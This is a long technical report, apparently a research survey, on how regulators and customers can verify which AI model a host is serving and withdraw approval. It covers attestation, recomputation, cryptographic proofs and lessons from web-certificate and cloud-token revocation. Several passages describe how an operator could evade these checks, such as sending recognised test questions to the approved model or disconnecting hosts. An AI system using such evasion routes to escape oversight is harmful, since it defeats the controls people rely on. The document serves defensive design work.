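For *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations*, Duddu and He (2026) built a system that lets people who don't trust one another run a language model on their combined private data. The system hashes the model's weights once at start-up and reuses the digest, because hashing them again for every request would be far too slow. For each answer, it signs a statement covering the instructions, the private input, the model's digest and the output.

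Hashing three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters took 58 to 65 seconds each. At the same rate per parameter, a 70-billion-parameter model would take about eight and a half minutes. Once the model was running, hashing and signing each answer's data added 0.07% to 0.13% to the time in a question-answering test when the hardware signed the statements. It added 0.003% to 0.005% when the hardware certified a signing key once and the protected program then signed with that key.

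These percentages look especially small because the answers were slow. A second model took 8.6 seconds to check each answer for leaks of private data. In a task that compared several people's data, hashing and signing with the hardware took about 6 to 11 milliseconds per participant. The same delay would add about 2% to a half-second wait for a chat reply to begin, an increase most services could probably accept.

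Reusing the digest is safe only if the weights can't change after the program hashes them. The protected memory is meant to stop outsiders from changing them, but it would not stop the program from loading a second model under the first one's digest. A reviewer would have to confirm that the program can't do this. If the program allows updates, it must hash the new weights before using them.

Attestation can also cover safeguards, which a weight digest can't. Duddu and He sign separate statements for the model that looks for leaks and the model that rewrites leaking answers. Bicakci's design for scoring grant applications measures the scoring rules and the prompt template along with the model. A registry could use the same approach to tell Fable 5 from Mythos 5. Bicakci stresses that the attestation would show only that the approved system ran, not that its decision was good.

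### How much protected hardware slows serving

*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) compared protected and unprotected serving on the same machine with eight NVIDIA B200 chips. Protection reduced a large model's output by about 1.5% on four chips and about 3% on eight. On a single chip with modified serving software, the loss was usually too small to measure, but with a standard version of the software, another model lost 34% to 39% of its output.

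Most of the avoidable delay came from the commands that the main processor sends to the GPU. Encrypting this channel raised the time per command from about 3.5 to 15.7 microseconds. One common serving program sent about 185 commands for each step of text generation, so encryption added roughly 2.3 milliseconds per step. Bundling the commands removes most of this delay. When a model runs on several chips, the remaining delay comes mainly from encrypting the data they exchange, so it depends on how the operator divides the model among them.

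The low figures are credible but may not apply to every service. The researchers work for Confidential.ai, a company in this business, and many of their measurements were single runs with an error of about two percentage points. One eight-chip setting showed a loss of 4.8% in one run and about 1% in another, while two sets of five repeats gave 2.8% and 3.6%. The loss was larger for short answers, at about 14% for 256 tokens. The researchers did not time attestation or the protected machine's start-up, and they assumed that the protection works.

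*ENCLAVEX* (Schambach, Arnautov and colleagues, 2026) found a much larger loss of output on an earlier NVIDIA chip, the H200. Protection reduced the output of an 8-billion-parameter model by 63% when the chip handled one request at a time and by 35% when it handled 64 at once. The two studies used different chips, models and software, so the difference between their results doesn't measure progress between chip generations.

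An operator that needs 500 unprotected hosts would need about 515 protected ones at a 3% loss, but about 770 at a 35% loss. Anyone planning to require attestation should therefore measure the loss on the operator's own software before assuming it is negligible.

Schambach and colleagues also timed the attestation. Checking the protected machine and its GPU took an average of 1.16 seconds over 100 runs. This figure excludes network delay because both sides of the exchange ran on the same computer. They also skipped one signature check, because the equipment was a pre-production version, and any GPU measurements that the verification software didn't yet support. A production system might take longer.

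At that speed, generating a new hardware report for every chat message would more than triple a half-second wait. A host could instead attest once a minute in the background and sign each answer with a key that the hardware has certified. The example fleet would then produce about eight hardware reports a second.

### Withholding the key to a model

Attestation can also control whether a host can use a model. The developer encrypts the weights and gives the key to a separate service. When a host starts, the service checks the host's attestation and releases the key only if the hardware and software match the developer's policy. An operator who modifies the serving program does not receive the key and cannot decrypt the weights.

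In Schambach and colleagues' system, this service runs in its own protected environment, so users can attest it too. It checks the virtual machine, the GPU and finally the serving program. The last check is necessary because a Kubernetes administrator can enter a protected virtual machine and act with full privileges inside it. The service therefore gives the key only to the serving program, and the researchers also disabled the functions an administrator could use to copy the program's memory.

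A registry could revoke a model by having the same service stop releasing the model's decryption key. A host that restarted would then be unable to decrypt the weights, but a running host has already decrypted them and doesn't need the key again. If each of the 500 hosts restarted once every 30 days, on dates spread evenly over the month, half would still be serving the revoked model after 15 days.

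The serving program also needs a timer that deletes the weights from memory unless the host receives a new approval, so that copies already running stop too. Attestation makes this timer much harder to remove than an ordinary software check, because removing it changes the program's measurement and the service then refuses the key. Together, attestation and the timer would enforce a short-lived approval on chips that operators can already buy, whereas chips with built-in licensing exist only as designs. Schambach and colleagues tested attestation and serving speed but not the withdrawal of approval, so this use still needs an experiment.

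The timer must keep running when the operator pauses the virtual machine, and it would not affect unencrypted copies of the model elsewhere. The protected hardware must also resist attacks by its owner. Duddu and He do not cover side-channel attacks, which infer secrets from signs such as timing or memory use, and neither do Schambach and colleagues. Schnabl and colleagues cite several known attacks on protected environments.

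### Testing the answers for a substitute

Customers who receive only text can test whether it probably comes from the approved model. They record how that model performs on a set of questions, later ask the service the same questions, and check whether the results differ by more than chance would explain.

The benchmark scores from Schnabl and colleagues can be used to estimate how many questions a customer would need to ask to detect a substituted model. Suppose an approved model answers 58.9% of questions correctly and a cheaper substitute answers 51.4%. A customer could ask 374 questions and raise an alarm at 204 or fewer correct answers. By standard statistical formulas, this test would raise a false alarm about an honest host about 5% of the time and miss the substitute about 10% of the time. Running it daily would produce about 18 false alarms a year. Cutting the false-alarm rate to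 0.1%, with the same chance of missing the substitute, would take about 830 questions.

These error rates were calculated, not measured in a trial, and they assume the customer knows both models' true scores. Each score comes from only 500 prompts, so it could easily be off by four percentage points. A test that compares the wording of answers, or the probabilities the model assigns to different words, could use more of the information in each reply and might need fewer questions.

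The choice of questions matters more than their number. On a benchmark of toxic and manipulative prompts, the 16-bit and 4-bit versions produced toxic output in 2.6% and 2.4% of cases. Telling the versions apart by this difference would take about 52,000 prompts at the 5% and 10% error rates. A general-knowledge test might therefore quickly detect a harmless quantized copy but miss a fine-tuned model that no longer refuses one important type of request.

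A host can also make substitution harder to detect by substituting on only some requests. If it sends one request in ten to the substitute, the expected difference in scores falls from 7.5 percentage points to 0.75, and the customer would need about 37,000 questions instead of 374 to detect it. A host that recognises the test questions could send all of them to the approved model and pass every time. To prevent this, testers would have to use ordinary accounts and keep writing new questions that resemble normal traffic.

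A test can fail for innocent reasons. A vendor may change the hidden instructions it gives the model, or openly pass some requests to another model, as Anthropic does when it sends flagged Fable 5 requests to Opus 4.8. A failed test is therefore a good reason to investigate but weak grounds for shutting down a service.

### Recomputing a sample of answers

An auditor with a trusted copy of the approved model can rerun some of a host's requests and compare the results. If a fraction f of the host's answers come from another model and the auditor recomputes m answers chosen at random, the chance of picking at least one substituted answer is

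1 − (1 − f)^m.

If 1% of answers are substituted, rechecking 299 answers gives a 95% chance of finding at least one substitute. In the example fleet, rechecking one request in a thousand would mean two rechecks a second, which is half the work of a single host. If one of the 500 hosts secretly ran a revoked model, the auditor would recheck one of its answers after about four minutes on average. The rechecks take little enough compute to run continuously, and they don't delay users because the auditor runs them after the reply is sent.

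The calculation assumes that a recheck always detects a substituted model and never flags an honest host. In practice, the same weights can give slightly different results on different chips, because chips round numbers and may add them in different orders. A small difference can change one word, after which the rest of the answer may diverge. The auditor can allow for this by accepting close matches, but too loose a threshold may also let through a quantized copy.

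Recomputation also requires the host to save each prompt, the model's settings and any random numbers used to choose words. The auditor would see customers' private requests and need the developer's weights. The operator must not know which requests the auditor will pick, or it could use the approved model for those alone. The auditor should draw the sample from a gateway or from users, because an operator that chooses which records to hand over can leave out answers from a substituted model.

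### Proving the computation

A cryptographic proof lets an auditor check a model's output without having the weights or repeating the computation. The provider publishes a commitment to the weights, a short value that binds the provider to them without revealing them. It can then prove, for each answer, that those weights produced it.

Liao, Xi and colleagues (2026), in *VRMaaS*, built such a system for reward models, which developers use to score other models' answers during training. The system breaks the calculation into smaller tasks, such as multiplying two tables of numbers. To check each multiplication without repeating it, the auditor tests an equation at randomly chosen points, where a wrong product would almost certainly fail. For operations that are hard to express this way, the proof shows that each input and output appear together in a published table.

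The researchers tested models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters on texts of 128 to 1,024 tokens. Producing the complete proof for one score took 49.8 to 206.1 seconds, and checking it took 1.94 to 5.11 seconds. At 2,000 requests a second, proving every request would require about 100,000 proofs in progress at once, even at the fastest proving time. Proving one request in 10,000 would require between 10 and 41. The researchers recommend the system for delayed audits and payments, not for immediate decisions.

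Proofs work on whole numbers, so the system has to convert the model's ordinary arithmetic. The proof therefore covers a slightly different calculation from the one an operator would normally run. When the original and converted models each compared pairs of answers, they agreed on which was better in 93.5% to 99% of cases. Because the two models can disagree, an approver would have to decide whether the approval extends to the converted model, and an auditor who recomputes answers can't treat every mismatch as evidence of fraud.

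A proof can also be valid but attached to the wrong claim. In one experiment, the researchers changed the details accompanying a standard proof in six ways, and it still passed. Their system links the proof to the request, the model's commitment, the settings and the verification program, and rejected every substitution they tried. A registry would need the same links to stop a host from presenting a proof for an approved model alongside an answer from a revoked one.

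The prototype is still a long way from proving an ordinary chat reply. A reward model gives one score, while a chat model generates text token by token. The proof also leaves out the first stage, converting text into the numbers the model processes. Bicakci considers such proofs impractical for models with tens of billions of parameters. Protected hardware is much faster, but its guarantee fails if someone compromises the hardware, whereas a proof doesn't depend on the host's chips.

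### Choosing a method

| Method | What it establishes | How often it can run | Delay for the user | Who must be trusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signature and hashes at loading | The files match the signed manifest | At each load | None per request | The operator, the host's software and the signer |
| Attestation | A measured program on genuine hardware loaded these weights | At start-up, then every minute or with each answer | Milliseconds for a signed answer, plus the slowdown from protected hardware | The chip maker and whoever reviewed the program |
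| Tests of answers | The answers resemble the approved model's | Daily, with hundreds or thousands of questions | None | Whoever recorded the reference answers |
| Recomputation | Sampled answers agree with the approved weights | Continuously, on a small sample | None | The auditor, who sees the prompts and has the weights |
| Cryptographic proof | The committed weights produced this result | On a very small sample | None if the proof follows later; otherwise about 50 to 206 seconds in the reward-model tests | The cryptography and whoever registered the commitment |

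An operator that only wants to avoid mistakes and tampered downloads should start with hashing, since it adds almost no overhead when done during the download. Hashing can't satisfy a regulator who suspects the operator. Attestation is the most practical of these methods for that regulator because it can identify the model before an answer leaves the host, while the others usually detect a substitute only after users have received its answers.

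A customer of an outside vendor has fewer ways to check which model is being served, because the vendor controls the files, the hardware and often the only copy of the weights. Unless the vendor offers attestation or proofs, the customer can only test the answers. For a high-risk model, a regulator could require attestation on every host and have an auditor recompute a sample of the answers. The audit could still expose an operator that had defeated the protected hardware.

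## Measurements of certificate revocation on the web

A web certificate is a signed statement that a public key belongs to a website, and browsers check it when they open a secure connection. If somebody steals the site's private key, the issuer can revoke the certificate. Browsers have tried to learn of revocations both by copying lists of them and by looking up certificates individually, which makes the web the longest-running large test of the two methods.

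### How a browser can learn of a revocation

The oldest method is the certificate revocation list (CRL), a signed file that contains the serial numbers of an issuer's revoked certificates, the date the list was issued and the date of the next list. In April 2026, APNIC downloaded a CRL from Let's Encrypt, the largest issuer. It held 1,562 serial numbers and was valid for nine days, so a browser that kept its copy could accept a revoked certificate for up to nine days. A browser checking only one certificate had to download the whole file.

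With the Online Certificate Status Protocol (OCSP), the browser sends the issuer one certificate's serial number, and the issuer signs a reply of "good", "revoked" or "unknown". The reply may be out of date, because the issuer usually takes the answer from its latest revocation list and the browser may reuse the reply until it expires. In APNIC's example, the reply expired after seven days.

In OCSP stapling, the website fetches the reply and sends it with its certificate, so the browser makes no extra query. The site supplies the evidence, much as Rivest wanted whoever seeks trust to do. However, a thief with the site's key can leave the reply out, and most browsers will connect anyway. A certificate can therefore include a marker called Must-Staple, which means the browser should reject the certificate if no reply comes with it.

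Browser makers can also collect the issuers' revocation lists and send every browser one compact file. Google's file for Chrome, called a CRLSet, contains a small selection of revocations, while Mozilla's CRLite for Firefox aims to cover them all. Finally, issuers can make certificates short-lived and revoke one by not renewing it.

### Revocation in 2015

*An End-to-End Measurement of Certificate Revocation in the Web's PKI* (Liu, Tome and colleagues, 2015) is the most complete early measurement, covering site owners, issuers and browsers. The researchers found about 5.1 million valid website certificates using 74 scans of the internet's IPv4 addresses, made between October 2013 and March 2015. They also downloaded the issuers' 2,800 revocation lists every day for six months.

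By the end, issuers had revoked more than 8% of the unexpired certificates. Most of these revocations followed Heartbleed, a flaw in the security software OpenSSL that might have exposed sites' private keys. Before Heartbleed, the share was just over 1%. *Revocation Statuses on the Internet* (2021) cites a separate measurement of 1.29% in the absence of a mass revocation.

The 8% figure overstates the danger because it includes certificates that sites had stopped using. Among the certificates servers were still presenting, just over 0.6% were revoked. In these cases, someone had the certificate revoked but failed to replace it on every machine. A company that withdraws an AI model could make the same mistake by forgetting one host.

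Liu and colleagues cite earlier work which found that, a month after Heartbleed was announced, only about 13% of the site owners who should have revoked their certificates had done so. Delivering revocation information faster cannot shorten this delay, because the delay occurs before the owner decides to revoke.

To check a certificate, a browser had to download a revocation list, which could be large, or wait for a reply to an OCSP lookup. Half of the lists were smaller than 900 bytes, but the small ones covered few certificates. For the median certificate, the browser would have needed a 51-kilobyte list, and the largest list was 76 megabytes. An OCSP exchange usually took less than a kilobyte, but the browser had to wait for it. ImperialViolet's *Revocation checking and Chrome's CRL* (2012), a post by Google's Adam Langley, reported a median wait of about 300 milliseconds and a mean of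 nearly a second, so some replies must have been very slow.

Liu and colleagues built 244 test cases to find out which browsers checked for revoked certificates, and ran them on 30 combinations of browser and operating system. No browser passed every test with its default settings. Internet Explorer made the most checks. Firefox never downloaded a revocation list, and Chrome made most of its checks only for extended-validation certificates, which issuers grant after stricter identity verification. No mobile browser checked for revocation.

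The other methods added little protection. Only about 3% of certificates came exclusively from servers that supported stapling, although the scans probably missed some of those servers. Chrome's CRLSets contained 0.35% of the revocations the researchers found. Revocation therefore gave users little protection at the time, but these figures describe software that is now more than ten years old.

### Why browsers failed open

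In the 2015 tests, every browser except Internet Explorer accepted a site's certificate if the browser couldn't obtain revocation information. Browser makers had practical reasons for this behaviour, called failing open. A hotel's Wi-Fi network may block status servers until a guest logs in, but the login page may use a certificate. A browser that rejected certificates it couldn't check would keep the guest from logging in. ImperialViolet's *No, don't enable revocation checking* (2014) adds that if browsers rejected such certificates, attackers could take down many websites by overloading one issuer's status server, and that issuers might not be able to afford the defences.

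A revocation check that fails open is ineffective against the attackers it is meant to stop. Langley compared such a check to "a seat-belt that snaps when you crash". To exploit a stolen key, an attacker usually has to intercept traffic between the browser and the website, and an attacker who can do that can generally block the browser's status query too.

Some attackers can redirect a site's traffic but cannot block the status server. They can save a "good" reply before the revocation and staple it until it expires. They can also obtain a new certificate from another issuer, since controlling the site's traffic lets them pass the usual test of ownership. Chrome therefore stopped making most online checks and relied on its CRLSets.

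Liu and colleagues saw the same weakness but thought browsers should refuse a certificate they can't check, because this would warn users and put pressure on issuers with unreliable servers. Issuers could spread the load by having other companies' servers cache their lists and replies. GRC's *Why hasn't revocation been fixed?* reports that its staff had used Firefox's strict setting since it first appeared and had "never encountered a single problem". That is encouraging, but one company's experience is weak evidence of how the setting would work for hotel guests or people with poor connections. *Revocation Statuses on the Internet* cites a study that found status servers too unreliable for Must-Staple.

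A list downloaded in advance avoids part of this dilemma. Netcraft's *Certificate revocation* points out that someone who moves to a hostile network still has the lists their browser downloaded earlier. At the time, this helped with few certificates, because Chrome downloaded lists only for certificates that lacked OCSP, just over 4% of the total. Langley saw a similar advantage in CRLSets, since an attacker has to block the updates continuously from the moment of revocation, rather than just block a lookup during the attack.

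Continuous blocking is hard for a stranger in a café, though not for the operator of an AI host.

### The Apple outage of November 2020

Apple uses OCSP to check programs as well as websites. When a user opens an application on a Mac, a system process called trustd may check with Apple's server whether Apple has revoked the developer's certificate. On 12 November 2020, the day Apple released a new version of macOS, that server became extremely slow. Daring Fireball's *MacOS Big Sur Launch Overwhelmed Apple’s CDN* (2020) quotes a report of applications taking minutes to launch, including on Macs running older versions of macOS. The failure left many users unable to open their everyday applications for several hours, according to The Eclectic Light Company's *Last Week on My Mac* (2020).

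The check was supposed to fail open. Offline Macs could still launch applications, and AppleInsider's *Apple system issue causing app install runtime problems* reported that users could fix the problem by blocking trustd's connection or disconnecting from the internet. In *Apple Server Outage Makes Mac Apps Hang on Launch* (2020), a collection of posts from the time, the developer Jacopo Jannone explains why the check didn't fail open during the outage. The server was still reachable but slow, so the Mac kept waiting for a reply instead of skipping the check.

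Apple later blamed both a configuration error that interfered with how Macs cached replies and a separate fault in its content delivery network, the servers that distribute its files. Macs without a cached reply would have had to query the server again, adding to its load during the outage.

The developer Jeff Johnson noticed that Apple then appeared to lengthen the cache period from five minutes to half a day. This made launches less dependent on the server, but a Mac could now use an old reply for much longer. Apple also promised to add an encrypted protocol, better protection against server failure and a way to opt out within a year. As that year ended, the Mac writer Howard Oakley could find no opt-out.

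A few weeks before the outage, Apple mistakenly revoked the certificate for some of HP's printer software, and the software stopped working for many users. Fast revocation checks spread the error within minutes. An approver who can stop a model everywhere at once therefore needs some protection against revoking the wrong one, such as a second person's signature.

A model-serving fleet could fail the way the Macs did. If each host in the example receives four requests a second and every lookup hangs for 30 seconds, 120 requests will be waiting at each host, or 60,000 across the fleet. Each host needs a time limit for lookups, perhaps 200 milliseconds, after which it applies its rule for a failed check. Short-lived approvals avoid the wait, as long as hosts renew them in the background.

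### Privacy and the end of OCSP at Let's Encrypt

The issuer learns from every OCSP query which website someone at a particular internet address is visiting. Browsers usually send these queries unencrypted, so anyone along the route can also read them. *OCSP Service Has Reached End of Life* (Aas, 2025) gives this privacy risk as the main reason Let's Encrypt switched off its OCSP service on 6 August 2025. Let's Encrypt did not keep the information, but it might have stored some by accident, and a court could have ordered it to collect more.

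Cost was the other reason. At its peak earlier that year, the service received about 340 billion queries a month, or more than 140,000 a second. Let's Encrypt's own servers handled 15,000 queries a second, and a donated content delivery network answered the rest. The example fleet would make 2,000 lookups a second with no caching, about a seventieth of the peak load. Query volume is therefore a much weaker objection to per-request checks for models than it was for certificates.

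Let's Encrypt also ended support for Must-Staple. According to its *Ending OCSP Support in 2025*, only a very small percentage of its customers had requested certificates with the marker. Must-Staple offered the strict check that critics of failing open wanted, but a site that used it risked going offline whenever it couldn't get a fresh OCSP response.

### Getting every revocation into a browser

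Let's Encrypt now publishes revocations only as lists, which makes their size a problem again. The full set of lists for the web is about 300 megabytes, according to Mozilla's *CRLite*, and browsers would have to download them repeatedly.

CRLite compresses this information into a file with two layers. The first layer is a filter that flags every revoked certificate but also some good ones. Mozilla knows the web's certificates from public logs, so it can run them all through the filter in advance and record corrections in the second layer. The browser can then check any of these certificates without error and without revealing which site it is visiting.

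An earlier version of the file was too large for general use because, by mid-2024, it would have required about 26 megabytes of downloads every ten days. In *Clubcards for the WebPKI*, Schanck (2025) made it smaller by encoding each issuer's certificates separately, since some issuers revoke far more often than others. On 31 October 2024, the new file used 7 megabytes to cover 903 million current certificates, 8.7 million of them revoked. That is less than one byte per revoked certificate, compared with an average of 38 bytes per entry in the lists Liu and colleagues measured.

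Between full downloads, the browser receives small updates with the latest revocations. Schanck calculated how much data each user would need at different intervals.

| Time between updates | Time between full downloads | Data per user per day |
|---|---|---|
| 6 hours | 20 days | 493 kilobytes |
| 12 hours | 45 days | 279 kilobytes |
| 24 hours | 90 days | 193 kilobytes |
| 48 hours | 180 days | 150 kilobytes |

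The entire saving in the table comes from downloading the full file less often, not from sending updates less often. Schanck assumes that an update covering twice the time is twice as large, so the updates total about 107 kilobytes a day however often they are sent. The browser has to search every update since the last full file, which takes about 10 microseconds per update. With a full file every 45 days, six-hour updates would use the same 279 kilobytes a day as 12-hour updates, but the browser would have to search more of them, up to 180, in about 1.8 milliseconds.

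The calculation also relies on a form of compression that Firefox did not yet support. The six-hour updates that users downloaded averaged about 54 kilobytes, twice the calculated size.

Checking revocation locally with CRLite was faster than querying OCSP servers. In one experiment, turning on CRLite cut the average time to set up a secure connection from 172.4 to 143.4 milliseconds, mainly because Firefox made fewer OCSP queries. Insufficient Coffee (2020) reported telemetry showing that an older version of CRLite was faster than OCSP in almost 99% of checks.

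CRLite handled about 93% of the revocation checks made by users of Firefox's test version. Another 5% involved certificates missing from CRLite's file, probably a mix of very new certificates and ones from private issuers, and the remaining 2% came from users who had not downloaded the file. The missing new certificates matter because certificates are most likely to be revoked soon after issue.

Mozilla turned on CRLite for all desktop users in Firefox 137, with updates every 12 hours and about 300 kilobytes of data a day. It scheduled OCSP checks for ordinary domain-validated certificates to end in Firefox 142. APNIC still lists Firefox as an OCSP user because Firefox refused a revoked certificate in APNIC's test. But a browser using CRLite would also refuse that certificate, so the result doesn't show which method Firefox used.

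Chrome still uses a selection of revocations, called a CRLSet, and Mozilla estimates that recent CRLSets contain about 1% of all revocations. Schanck quotes a 2024 message from a Chrome developer saying that Chrome should now block, within 24 to 48 hours, certificates revoked for a compromised key, so the selection has become more useful than that percentage suggests. However, issuers give no specific reason for roughly half of all revocations, so Google cannot pick out every dangerous one. A model registry could avoid this problem by requiring approvers to record how urgent each withdrawal is.

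### Shorter lifetimes

Web certificates are also becoming shorter-lived. Let's Encrypt was due to begin moving from 90-day to 45-day certificates in May 2026, as part of a change that affects every publicly trusted issuer. A Let's Encrypt forum contributor writes in *Plea to extend Let's Encrypt support to OCSP* that the industry plans to limit certificates to 47 days by 2029, and that certificates lasting about six days are optional for site owners.

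APNIC doubts that cutting certificate lifetimes to 45 days will improve security much, because attackers now do their damage in minutes or hours. That is a fair criticism of using short lifetimes in place of revocation, but they still limit how long a browser that never receives a revocation will accept the certificate. They also let issuers drop old entries from their revocation lists sooner. Schanck estimates that with a 90-day maximum, Firefox might need only the 107 kilobytes of daily updates, without repeated full downloads.

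When certificates last only six days, expiry starts to replace revocation. A nine-day-old revocation list doesn't help a browser, because any six-day certificate on it has already expired. Langley argued for certificates valid for a few days because an issuer could then be offline for six hours without anybody noticing. Sites would renew their certificates automatically before they expired, just as hosts can renew model approvals well before expiry.

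### How far the comparison applies to AI models

The size of the list was a serious problem for browsers but should hardly matter to a model registry. A file with the usual 32-byte digest for each of 1,000 approved models would be 32 kilobytes, smaller than the list needed to check the median certificate in 2015. All 500 hosts could download it every ten seconds at a combined 1.6 megabytes per second. If fine-tuned and quantized copies brought the total to a million digests, the file would be 32 megabytes, and it would be better for the registry to send only the changes.

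An allowlist is practical when there are few items to list. Listing all 903 million good certificates by digest would take about 29 gigabytes, so browsers have to use a compressed record of the revoked ones instead. A blocklist is reasonably safe for certificates because altering a certificate breaks its signature, but a blocklist of model digests is easy to evade.

Browser makers serve anonymous people on every kind of network, and a user who can't open a page may switch to another browser. A model's hosts, by contrast, usually sit in data centres with reliable connections, and a contract or licence could require their operators to fail closed. Privacy is also easier to protect, because a host that renews its approval once a minute reveals nothing about individual users. But lookups on every request would show the registry how much traffic each model gets, which an operator may want to keep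 secret.

Langley's case against failing open applies only partly to models. A stolen certificate is normally dangerous only when an attacker controls part of the network, and that attacker can block the check. A revoked model can do harm without such an attacker if an honest operator has not heard about the revocation. Langley made a similar exception for signed programs, because someone who emails a malicious program often cannot block the recipient's status check, so the check is useful even if it fails open. For an honest operator, a model check that fails open is much better than none, but it offers almost no protection against an operator who deliberately disconnects the host.

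The delay that drove browsers away from OCSP is also less of an obstacle when serving models. Mozilla measured a median lookup of 100 milliseconds, more than twice the roughly 40 milliseconds that the rest of the connection takes. A model's answer takes several seconds, so the same lookup would add little to the wait. Apple's outage is more relevant, because a registry that stops responding can hold up a slow service as easily as a fast one.

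The web's update intervals are the part of its revocation system least worth copying. A revoked certificate usually endangers only users whose traffic an attacker can intercept, whereas a revoked model may give a harmful answer to any user. With Firefox's 12-hour interval, the example fleet could answer 86.4 million requests before a revocation arrived, and nearly 1.6 billion with a nine-day list like the one APNIC downloaded.

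## Measurements of revocation in cloud services and AI software

Cloud services often withdraw permissions, for example when an employee leaves or somebody steals a password. Their servers are in data centres with reliable connections, so they resemble the hosts of AI models more closely than browsers do. Some published figures for how quickly a withdrawal takes effect are measurements, but many are only default settings or limits from vendors' documentation.

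### How Google's Zanzibar limits staleness

Google Drive and YouTube use a system called Zanzibar to check whether a person has permission to open a file or private video. *Zanzibar* (Pang, Caceres and colleagues, 2019) describes how Google built it. The system holds more than two trillion permission entries and keeps a full copy in each of more than 30 locations, so most checks need only nearby data.

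A nearby copy of an access list may be slightly out of date. Suppose Alice removes Bob from a document's list of readers and then asks Charlie to add new text. If a server still has the old list, Bob could read the new text.

Zanzibar prevents this with a token called a zookie, which encodes a time. When Charlie saves the text, Drive queries Zanzibar to confirm that he may edit the document. Zanzibar checks the latest permission data and returns a zookie, which Drive stores with the new text. When Bob later tries to open the document, Drive includes the zookie in its query, and Zanzibar has to use permission data at least as recent as the zookie. Alice removed Bob before Charlie saved the text, so that data includes the removal and Zanzibar denies him access. This works because Google's database timestamps changes in causal order, even when they happen on different continents.

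If the nearby copy is too old for the zookie, the server has to fetch newer data from another region. Google's copies confirm how current they are every eight seconds, so a nearby server can usually handle a zookie that is more than ten seconds old. Pang and colleagues found that checks with zookies this old were about 100 times as common as checks with newer ones.

A zookie guarantees that the data is newer than a particular event, but not that it is, say, less than a minute old. If Charlie never adds any text, Bob's requests carry the old zookie, and Zanzibar may briefly keep letting him in. Revoking a model is like removing Bob when nobody has written anything new, because nothing prompts the host to fetch fresher data. A registry could address this by issuing a token with each revocation. Gateways would attach the latest token to every request, and a host with an older copy of the registry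 would have to update it before answering. The host would still need a timer, because a gateway might not have received the latest token.

Zanzibar also shows that checking permission on every request is feasible at a very large scale. In one week of December 2018, it handled up to 4.2 million checks a second, 2,100 times as many as the example fleet would make. For checks with older zookies, the median delay peaked at about 3 milliseconds, the 99th percentile at 20 milliseconds and the 99.9th percentile at 93 milliseconds. With these peak delays, about two requests a second in the example fleet would wait longer than 93 milliseconds, plus network time for the check and its reply.

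Google reported availability above 99.999% over three years. A registry with 99.999% availability would be down for about 26 seconds in 30 days. Hosts that fail closed would turn away about 52,000 requests over those 30 days, compared with 5.2 million for the 99.9% registry assumed earlier.

However, Google counted a check as successful if the answer came within five seconds, or 15 seconds when the check needed newer data. A five-second pause would be a serious fault in a chat service that normally starts replying in half a second. Zanzibar ran on more than 10,000 servers, though a model registry would need far fewer. The paper gives no figure for how long people keep access after someone revokes it, which an approver of AI models would most want to know.

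### Microsoft's long-lived tokens and revocation events

Microsoft chose a different design for Entra ID, the service that signs people in to its business software. Entra ID gives each application an access token, a signed statement of what the user may do. Exchange, Microsoft's email service, checks the token's signature and expiry date without contacting Entra ID. An ordinary token is therefore an approval that lasts 60 to 90 minutes. Insinuator's *Token Theft in Microsoft Entra ID (Part 2 of 4)* (2026) points out that a stolen token can keep working for up to 90 minutes after an administrator disables the account.

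According to Insinuator, Microsoft doesn't check every call with Entra ID because this would be too expensive at its scale. Zanzibar suggests that the cost is manageable for a company that keeps copies of its permission data close to every service. Microsoft also tried shorter token lifetimes, but found that they "degrade user experiences and reliability without eliminating risks". Model approvals that last only seconds could have the same problems, although Microsoft's tokens go to laptops and phones, which have less reliable connections than a model's hosts.

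Microsoft's continuous access evaluation combines pushed revocation with long-lived tokens. When an administrator disables an account or resets a password, Entra ID notifies participating services, which start refusing the user's tokens. Because Microsoft relies on these notifications, it allows the tokens to last up to 28 hours.

Researchers for the security blog Insinuator tested four Microsoft services against eight kinds of event. After each event, they sent a request every ten seconds until the service refused one.

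| Change | Microsoft's documented time | Insinuator's measurements |
|---|---|---|
| An administrator disables an account, resets a password or ends a user's sessions | Near real time, but up to 15 minutes | Mostly 10 to 40 seconds for SharePoint and Teams; up to 5 minutes for Exchange; a few seconds to several minutes for Microsoft Graph |
| Microsoft's software rates a user as high-risk | Near real time, but up to 15 minutes | Often 2 to 5 minutes |
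| A user moves to a forbidden network | Instant | 0 seconds every time |
| An administrator changes an access policy or a group's membership | Up to a day, or two hours for some policy changes | Not tested |

At 2,000 requests per second, a model-serving fleet would answer 80,000 requests in 40 seconds and 600,000 in five minutes. The researchers made only three measurements for each combination of service and event, so the results roughly indicate typical delays but cannot establish the longest one.

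Services can react instantly when a user moves to a forbidden network because they already hold the list of permitted networks and can check each request against it without waiting for a message. But if an administrator changes the list, the new version may take up to a day to reach the services. Withdrawing a model also changes a list, so a registry built this way would have to send withdrawals as urgent events instead of waiting for the ordinary copying of policies.

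The 28-hour lifetime matters if a message gets lost, or if the reason for withdrawing access doesn't trigger one. The example fleet could answer about 202 million requests in 28 hours, compared with 10.8 million in 90 minutes. Of the 740 services whose tokens the researchers could inspect, 33 supported continuous access evaluation, and only seven of those issued 28-hour tokens, fewer than Microsoft's documentation might suggest. Administrators can restore the usual 60 to 90 minutes by setting a rule on how often users must sign in.

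A bigger weakness is that the application chooses whether to request a token that these events can cancel. A thief who steals the credential used to obtain new tokens, and can use it from another device, can request ordinary tokens instead. Microsoft's own applications often requested ordinary tokens too. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Entra ID Continuous Access Evaluation and Microsoft 365* (2026) argues that after four and a half years they should use the cancellable tokens whenever possible. A model registry should not give hosts this choice, because an operator who wanted to keep a revoked model running would choose an approval that nobody could cancel.

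Work already in progress can also outlast a revocation. If several people are editing a document together, a policy change may not remove one of them until that person closes the document or the program, or until an hour has passed if the company restricts access by location. Undoing a revocation takes time too. When an administrator disables an account and immediately enables it again, SharePoint and Teams typically take 15 minutes to recognise the change, and Exchange takes 35 to 40. An approver who revoked the wrong model could similarly face an outage that continued long after they reversed the decision.

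Microsoft has extended the system to some accounts that belong to software instead of people. Collab365's *Risky Entra apps can lose access tokens within minutes* (2026) reports that supported programs can lose access to Microsoft Graph within minutes if an administrator disables or deletes their accounts. An operator could use this to cut off an AI agent's access to company data while the model was still running.

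### Policy files downloaded at intervals

Open Policy Agent is free software that decides whether to allow a request, using rules and data stored on the same machine. An operator could give it a list of approved models and have each host query the software before answering. Open Policy Agent normally downloads its rules and data periodically, together in a file called a bundle.

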